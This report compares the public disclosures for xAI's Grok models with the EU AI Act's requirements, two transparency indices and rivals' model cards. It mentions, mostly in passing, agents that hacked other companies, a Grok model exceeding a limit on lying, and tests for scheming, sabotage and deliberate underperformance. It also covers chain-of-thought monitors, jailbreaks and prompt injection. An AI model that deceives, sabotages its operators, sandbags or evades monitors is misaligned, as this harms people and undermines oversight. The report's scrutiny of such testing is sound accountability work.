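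The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires publication by the day the model goes on the EU market. The dates on xAI's summaries for Grok 4.5 and 4.6 meet that deadline. The Grok 4.5 summary is dated six days before the model's European launch, and the Grok 4.6 summary is dated the day that model launched. Europeans also waited less for the Grok 4.5 model card, because they got the model six days after Americans did.

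In both versions, SpaceXAI reports the size of its training data in very broad bands: more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. Maynard points out in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* that a small open model with three billion parameters falls in the same top band for text. SpaceXAI used public datasets, licensed material, other private datasets, its own web crawler, conversations with Grok and AI-generated data.

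The table compares the two versions with the more demanding parts of the template.

| The template asks for | Version of 8 July | Version of 12 August |
|---|---|---|
| Name and link for each large public dataset | None named | None named |
| Description of other public datasets | Blank | General description |
| Most important domain names crawled | Types of site only | Types of site, with X as an example |
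| Crawler's behaviour, for example at paywalls | Says only that it scans pages | Same |
| AI models used to generate data | "Grok" | Grok 4.3 |
| Measures to respect copyright opt-outs | "Opt-out signals" | Also instructions attached to web content |
| Link to the copyright policy (optional) | Blank | Blank |
| Link to earlier versions of the summary | Not applicable | None |

The missing dataset names are a serious gap. The Commission counts a public dataset as large if it makes up more than 3 percent of the public datasets used for one type of content, such as text. A company could have no large datasets to report only if it used at least 34 public datasets for each type, because 33 datasets of 3 percent each add up to 99 percent. SpaceXAI doesn't claim to have used that many. In the box for the list, it writes that its main source was data "from publicly available sources from the Internet",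 which is true of almost every language model.

The requirement to list domain names is more open to argument. In the template, the Commission tells large companies to list the top 10 percent of the domains they crawled, ranked by the amount of content taken, and gives "example.com" as the format. But elsewhere in the same notice it describes this as a summary in "narrative form". MLex reported the uncertainty this caused under the headline *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*. xAI could argue that its description of educational, government and document-sharing sites is a narrative summary. But the specific instruction is a better guide than the general phrase, and the Commission even suggests attaching the list as a downloadable file. SpaceXAI also writes only that the biggest domains "may comprise" such sites, so it doesn't firmly identify even the types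 of site.

A photographer who wants to know whether Grok was trained on her website can't find out from either version. The Commission recommends that companies voluntarily answer such questions individually, but xAI doesn't offer to do so in the summary.

Trade secrets are a weak excuse for these gaps. The Commission writes that it already weighed confidentiality when it designed the template, which is why the template requires little detail about licensed data and more about material that anyone can download. xAI is challenging California's data-summary law, arguing that it destroys trade secrets, but so far the company has responded to the European requirement with general descriptions rather than a challenge.

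The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin grades these documents from A+ to F for transparency and usefulness. Its *GPAI Training Transparency* gives the Grok 4.5 summary a C for both. One summary from the French developer Pleias got an A+ for both, so the template can be filled in properly, though this is easier for a company that trains on a small and open collection.

The lab's lists include several summaries for image models from Microsoft and Meta but none for Grok Imagine, xAI's image tool. They also don't name it among the 46 models whose summaries are missing. This doesn't prove a breach, because an older version of the tool might have the 2027 deadline. But xAI has published as little about the data used to train Grok Imagine, its most controversial product, as it has about the tool's safety tests.

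### Copyright without the copyright chapter

SpaceXAI ticks "No" on the template's question about whether it has signed a code that commits it to respecting copyright opt-outs. The answer is correct, but it concerns only the code of practice's copyright chapter, which contains the opt-out commitments. Maynard read it more broadly, to mean that xAI had not signed the code at all.

Under EU law, copyright owners can reserve their rights so that companies may not copy their work for data mining. Each provider needs a policy for finding and obeying those reservations. xAI does not appear to have published a separate copyright policy. The best public evidence of its approach is a few sentences in the training summary, which became more specific between July and August. SpaceXAI now says it obeys instructions not to use crawled content for training. It doesn't name the technical signals it recognises,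 such as robots.txt, a file that lists what crawlers may visit on a website, so publishers can't be sure which signal will work.

According to the August version, SpaceXAI also uses a US government list of notorious markets "as a signal" when it decides whether to exclude sites that repeatedly infringe copyright. The code's copyright chapter has a similar measure, but it relies on findings by European courts and authorities, and it requires signatories to exclude the sites rather than leaving the decision to them. The company's approach may still be adequate, because a company that has not signed the chapter can choose its own means of complying. The Commission has not said publicly whether it accepts this approach.

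### What the AI Office has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU. The office asked providers of systemic-risk models additional questions about Article 55.

The Commission did not name the recipients. Its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told Euractiv that they included some developers of the most advanced models but not all providers, because the Commission was already in close contact with some (Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The Commission wanted to know how developers protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. It separately sent questions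 about copyright to more than 30 companies that had not published a training summary or had not answered informal questions.

xAI could be in either group. It had published summaries by then, which makes the first reason for a copyright request less likely, but the four models without one might have attracted attention. Euractiv's report doesn't mention xAI, and a request for information is not an accusation in any case.

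The first publicly known cases concern other developers. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on the AI Office's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had hacked other companies. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers those incidents (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). In late November, the headline item on safety incidents in Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) still named only OpenAI and Anthropic. As of early December 2026, there is no publicly known AI Office request to xAI, and no proceeding or finding about Grok's documentation.

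Two European investigations involving Grok fall under laws other than the AI Act. In January 2026 the Commission opened a case against X under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, over sexualised images made with Grok. Since April 2025, Ireland's data protection authority has been examining whether X lawfully used Europeans' posts to train Grok. Neither case will decide whether xAI's technical documentation or training summary is adequate.

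If the AI Office found a breach, the penalty could be far larger than California's, up to 3 percent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also test a model itself and restrict its sale, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). For a weak training summary, a request to correct it is the more likely first step.

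### What outsiders can't judge

Companies send their documents to the AI Office through a secure platform, and the Act requires the Office to keep them confidential. An outsider therefore can't learn whether xAI has notified the Commission that Grok 4.6 poses systemic risk, filed a Model Report on time, or reported any serious incidents. The information for companies building on Grok may be just as hard to see if xAI shares it only under contract.

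This secrecy keeps attackers from seeing a full report on how a model's biology filter fails, which they could use, and a company may be more candid with a regulator than with the public. But when EU regulators say nothing, the public can't tell whether the documents are good, are bad and under discussion, or haven't been requested yet. A bank deciding whether to use Grok can't treat the Act's existence as evidence that someone has checked the model.

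The AI Office may also lack information it needs. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that safety reports depend on decisions that companies don't have to disclose as decisions, such as what counts as safe, which evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing. Lena proposes a public taxonomy of these choices, which would show a company's decisions without dictating them.

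xAI's decision to stop counting obvious role-play as lying is a choice of this kind. The AI Office can ask how many answers the new rule excluded and what Grok 4.6 would have scored under the old one. Under the confidentiality rules, though, the public might never hear the answer.

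## How xAI's disclosure compares with that of other developers

The AI Office keeps developers' filings confidential, so outsiders can compare xAI with its rivals only on what each company publishes. Two groups regularly make this comparison, and both rank xAI near the bottom. However, each based its rating on a Grok model that was out of date by the time the rating appeared.

### Fourteen points out of 100

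*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) rated 13 companies in December 2025. The researchers, from Stanford, Princeton and UC Berkeley, asked 100 yes-or-no questions about each company's main model and gave a point for each adequate public answer. Thirty-four questions cover what went into the model, such as data and computing power; 30 cover the model and its release; and 36 cover how people use it and how the company handles problems.

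xAI got 14 points, tied for last with the image company Midjourney. IBM got 95, and the average was about 41. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta belonged to a middle group that averaged 36.

xAI scored nothing on training data, the model's design, its risks, the safeguards trained into it, or monitoring after release. Four of its points were for release documents such as terms of use and a change log, and every company got at least two of those. It got three points for its acceptable use policy, two for measures that help customers use the model safely, one for reporting capability tests and one for disclosing that it trains on its own computers. The last three were for describing how the model should behave. That group includes a question on whether the company publishes a system prompt for at least one product, so the GitHub repository probably earned one of them.

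Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* gives the reasons for many of the zeros. xAI had written that it trained Grok 3 on a cluster with "10x the compute of previous state-of-the-art models", but this earned no point because it gave no absolute figure. xAI also earned no points for promising to use outside red teams, because it named none, or for describing risks in its draft framework, because the draft applied only to future models. The scoring is strict, but all developers faced the same questions.

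The main problem with using this score today is its age. The index rated each company's flagship model as of May 2025, which for xAI was Grok 3, so it doesn't cover any of xAI's model cards. xAI would score somewhat better now. The Grok 4.6 card would probably earn a point for publishing risk results at release, and the European training summary could earn one for listing how xAI obtains data. xAI would still lose points on computing power, the model's architecture and the code needed to repeat its tests. It might also lose the point for prompts, since the repository has none for Grok 4.6.

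Companies can also raise their scores by cooperating. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and scores rose by almost ten points on average after companies responded to the first drafts. xAI submitted nothing, so the researchers compiled its report. But Anthropic didn't submit a report either and still reached the middle group, so the lack of a submission can't fully explain xAI's score.

A high score doesn't mean that a model is safe, because a question about water use counts as much as one about testing for risks before release. The average score fell from 58 to 41 in a year, partly because the test became harder. In 2025, 55 of the 100 questions were new and some of the old ones became stricter. But some of the fall reflected a real decline in disclosure. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* reports that Meta, whose score fell from 60 to 31, released no technical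 report for its flagship model Llama 4.

### An F in the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index rates conduct as well as disclosure. The institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies under 37 headings, and seven outside experts graded the companies in six areas, though not every expert graded every area. The overall score is an average on the American grading scale, where an A+ is worth 4.3 and an F 0.

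xAI scored 0.65, which is an F. Anthropic came first with 2.66 and Mistral last with 0.33. xAI had been fourth in the previous edition, with a D, and fell to seventh.

| Area | xAI | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | D- | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Current harms | F | B- | C | C | D- |
| Safety frameworks | D | B- | C+ | C | C- |
| Existential safety | F | D+ | D+ | D | F |
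| Governance and accountability | F | B | C | C- | D+ |
| Information sharing | D | B+ | B- | B- | D+ |
| Overall score | 0.65 | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 | 1.32 |

The F for current harms reflects Grok's sexualised images, including images of minors. These images count seriously against xAI, but they are weak evidence about its documents. xAI's letter grades in the three areas that depend most on publication (risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing) average about 0.9, which would rank it fifth of nine, behind Meta and ahead of Mistral and the three Chinese companies.

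xAI has a published safety framework, which those four lack. It also signed the Seoul commitments and one chapter of the European code, whereas Meta declined to sign the code at all. On the other side, xAI publishes no document setting out how Grok should behave, has not filed a report under the G7's voluntary scheme for AI developers, and for the first time didn't answer the institute's survey.

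The grade for risk assessment may be unfair to xAI. The institute judged xAI on the Grok 4.1 card of November 2025, although the Grok 4.20 card, which contains xAI's only published sabotage audit, came out eight weeks before the institute stopped collecting evidence. It judged Anthropic on a card from April 2026. One reviewer complained of "gaping holes" in xAI's testing, including the lack of any data on AI research. xAI still had not published such data in June, but it did so with Grok 4.5 in July.

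The panel had no fixed weights for the headings within an area, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't recalculate the result. The institute also acknowledges that it must assume companies' reports are true and that it can't easily distinguish poor safety work from poor disclosure. Some headings measure neither safety work nor disclosure. For example, a company gets credit for taking a political position when it endorses a call to prohibit superintelligence.

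### Grok 4.6 beside its rivals' cards

Comparing the cards directly avoids some of these problems. The table compares SpaceXAI's Grok 4.6 card, from August 2026, with cards that Anthropic and OpenAI published that spring. The later date should favour xAI, which had several months to learn from its rivals. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) is the source for its deception tests, and the Future of Life Institute's grading sheets describe the dangerous-capability tests of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

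| | Grok 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 12 August 2026 | April 2026 | GPT-5.4: 5 March 2026; GPT-5.5: by early June |
| Length | 41 pages | 232 pages | GPT-5.5: at least 34 pages |
| Timing | Launch day or up to five days later | Anthropic published risk results at launch for Claude 4 in 2025 | OpenAI did so for o3 in 2025 |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Biology, chemistry, hacking; AI research only as a selling point | Biology, chemistry, hacking, AI research | Biology, chemistry, hacking, AI self-improvement |
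| Named outside testers | Scale AI, for refusals on radiological and nuclear weapons | UK AI Security Institute, for hacking; Dyno Therapeutics as a partner in biology | SecureBio, Irregular, and the American and British government institutes |
| Deception and sabotage | Lying and sycophancy; nothing on sabotage | Scheming and misalignment | Deception in realistic conversations; sabotage and scheming scenarios |
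| Incidents and failures admitted | No incidents | Case studies of the model's failures | Worse results on two monitoring tests, with an explanation |
| Stated grounds for release | Below thresholds that xAI doesn't state | A judgement on each threshold, with reasons | "High" but below "Critical" for biology and hacking, with safeguards |
| System prompts | None published for this model | Published for Anthropic's chat products | None found |

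xAI differs most from other developers in how it justifies releasing a model. Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be confident whether Opus 4.7 could help someone make known biological or chemical weapons, so it applied the protections required for a model that could. It judged the model to be below its next threshold, which covers new kinds of weapon, partly because expert testers found it weak at novel approaches. Meta rated Muse Spark "high risk" in chemistry and biology without safeguards and "moderate or lower" with them. Google reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached its alert threshold for hacking but not the critical level above it. Each of these companies states what it decided and why, whereas xAI claims that Grok 4.6 is below its thresholds without giving reasons that a reader could dispute.

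Some of the other developers' reasoning is also weak. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.7 could not yet automate AI research partly from one officer's impression after talking to staff and watching them work. xAI, by contrast, gives Grok 4.6's score on 29 real research tasks, but it doesn't say what score it would consider worrying.

Outside testing is more informative at OpenAI and Anthropic than at xAI because they name their testers, so readers know whom to ask about the work. The UK AI Security Institute had Anthropic's Opus 4.7 attack a simulated company network, and the model completed the equivalent of about five hours of human work on a task that would take a person more than ten. xAI's unnamed testers may have run equally demanding tests. However, the index's reviewers found almost no genuinely independent review at any company. OpenAI and Google offer to pay outside testers, and OpenAI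 disclosed that outside testers finished their tests only after a period of broad internal use.

OpenAI's deception testing went well beyond a question-and-answer benchmark. It took anonymised ChatGPT conversations, had GPT-5.4 rewrite the last reply in each, and labelled the results automatically to estimate how often the model would deceive real users. It also tested whether a second model could spot misbehaviour by reading GPT-5.4's reasoning. Misbehaviour was harder to spot than with GPT-5 in two groups of tests, one on scheming and one on memory. After examining samples, OpenAI attributed much of the decline to faulty grading and said it would drop both groups of tests from future cards until it had improved them.

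That explanation is convenient for OpenAI, and a sceptic could call it an excuse for removing bad results, but readers know that the tests are gone and can ask when they will return. xAI dropped its sabotage audit and two agent tests without telling anyone. Its disclosure on deception was much closer to its rivals' in April, with the Grok 4.20 card, than in August.

xAI is behind on jailbreaks as well. OpenAI replaced its StrongREJECT test in March with longer, adaptive attacks because it wanted something harder. xAI first reported a StrongREJECT score in August, though it also added long attacks of its own. OpenAI's card has a plain warning about its tests of instructions hidden in an agent's data: they came from the same data as the training, so they don't show how the model would cope with new attacks. xAI's card has no test of that kind at all.

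OpenAI and Anthropic report most real-world misuse in documents separate from their model cards. OpenAI published nine such reports between February 2024 and February 2026, and Anthropic described a cyber-espionage campaign run largely with its model. xAI explained Grok's worst failures of 2025 in public posts, but the Grok 4.6 card does not describe them. OpenAI also has a gap in its incident disclosure. It told the Future of Life Institute that it has no written rule requiring it to notify any outside body of a serious incident.

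### Published prompts and behaviour documents

xAI was once ahead on system prompts. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google and Meta published none for their leading systems. Anthropic published those of its chat products and promised to log changes, but it left out the descriptions of the model's tools and didn't cover the API. xAI's repository included its API prefix as well, and no other large developer offered such a detailed change history.

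That advantage lasted about six months. xAI made its last update in the same month as the institute's survey, while Anthropic kept publishing. The history was incomplete even at its best, as Willison found after the antisemitic posts of July 2025.

OpenAI and Anthropic also publish long documents describing the behaviour they train for, but xAI and Google have no equivalent. OpenAI's Model Spec is about 28,000 words long, has dated versions, and may be reused by anyone. Anthropic calls its document a constitution, and Meta has promised to publish a similar document. These documents can cover habits that a model learns in training, which prompt files don't show. If xAI had published one, readers could have checked whether Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions went against what the company intended.

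Anthropic's disclosure has also had gaps. For more than two years, its public constitution was a list of 58 short principles. In 2025 someone got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a much longer document about its character, and Anthropic confirmed that it had used the text in training. The company did not publish a full version until January 2026, when it released a new constitution.

### What developers commonly do

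Anthropic and OpenAI are a demanding standard for xAI because most developers publish less than these two. Wan and colleagues found that 12 of the 13 companies reported capability tests, but only four reported risk tests at release: AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI. Google and Meta were among those that did not. Only IBM published enough for outsiders to repeat its risk tests. No company disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, so outsiders could not rule out that a model had already seen the answers.

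The best-documented companies have also skipped or delayed reports, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.1 and Google with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Nor does a good model card guarantee that a company will keep its safety commitments. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause development unilaterally if their models become too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets this as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have a lasting replacement.

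xAI's critics are right that its cards fall short of Anthropic's and OpenAI's, but wrong if they suggest that every other serious developer meets that standard. The Future of Life Institute found no dangerous-capability results at all for the latest models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral.

### Whether safety reports make AI safer

All these comparisons assume that publishing more is better. The Future of Life Institute defends testing for rare disasters on the grounds that market forces often deal with routine faults but not with unlikely, very large harms. Customers who notice a chatbot giving bad answers switch to another, but they can't tell that it would help someone make a virus until someone tries. Publishing test results lets people without a stake in the product see whether the company looked for the danger.

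Disclosure also helps developers catch mistakes. When SpaceXAI compared the hacking ability of different companies' models, it had a misleading score of zero for Anthropic's Opus 4.8. It could correct that score only because Anthropic had published a result measured without safeguards.

A second argument for publication is that outsiders can hold a company to what it wrote, as they did when Grok Code Fast 1 exceeded xAI's limit on lying. Companies can still rewrite their commitments. xAI deleted that limit, and one of the index's reviewers thought that Anthropic's retreat on pausing had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". But people could criticise both companies for these changes only because the earlier texts were public.

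The critics' best point is that developers choose their own tests. One reviewer on the Future of Life Institute's panel found the developers' definition of dangerous capabilities too narrow and saw no discussion of how they had selected the risks. Wan and colleagues add that companies have a commercial incentive to be selective, because good capability results attract customers, while risk results can expose a company to lawsuits. Twelve companies published capability results and four published risk results, which fits that explanation. These are reasons to want independent testers and repeatable tests, but giving up the reports would leave outsiders with even less information.

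Reports can also reassure people without informing them. A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute called this "safety-washing", where companies promote their products as safer than the alternatives although the differences are marginal for the largest risks. For example, xAI praised Grok 4.7's safeguards without giving scores for refusals or jailbreaks. Long reports can have the same effect, because few customers will read 232 pages and many will probably rely on the company's own summary. Specialists read the details, but that takes time, and a customer who has to choose a model in the week of its launch can't wait for them.

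A LessWrong reader raised a more radical objection about Grok 4, arguing that refusals have almost nothing to do with existential risk. The reader thought refusal training might even do slight harm, since a model that always helps could be more useful for supervising other AI systems.

The objection is weaker for misuse than for AI takeover, and it applies to only part of a model card. People who think capability is what matters have the most reason to want the results of dangerous-capability tests and evidence that the model didn't deliberately underperform on them. If xAI publishes neither, outsiders can't tell whether a future Grok is hiding what it can do.

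By that standard, the Grok 4.6 card puts too much weight on refusals. Of its 25 safety results, 12 measure what the model refuses or can be talked into doing, 11 measure knowledge and skill, and 2 measure lying and sycophancy. None measures whether the model would sabotage its operators' work or deliberately underperform on a test.
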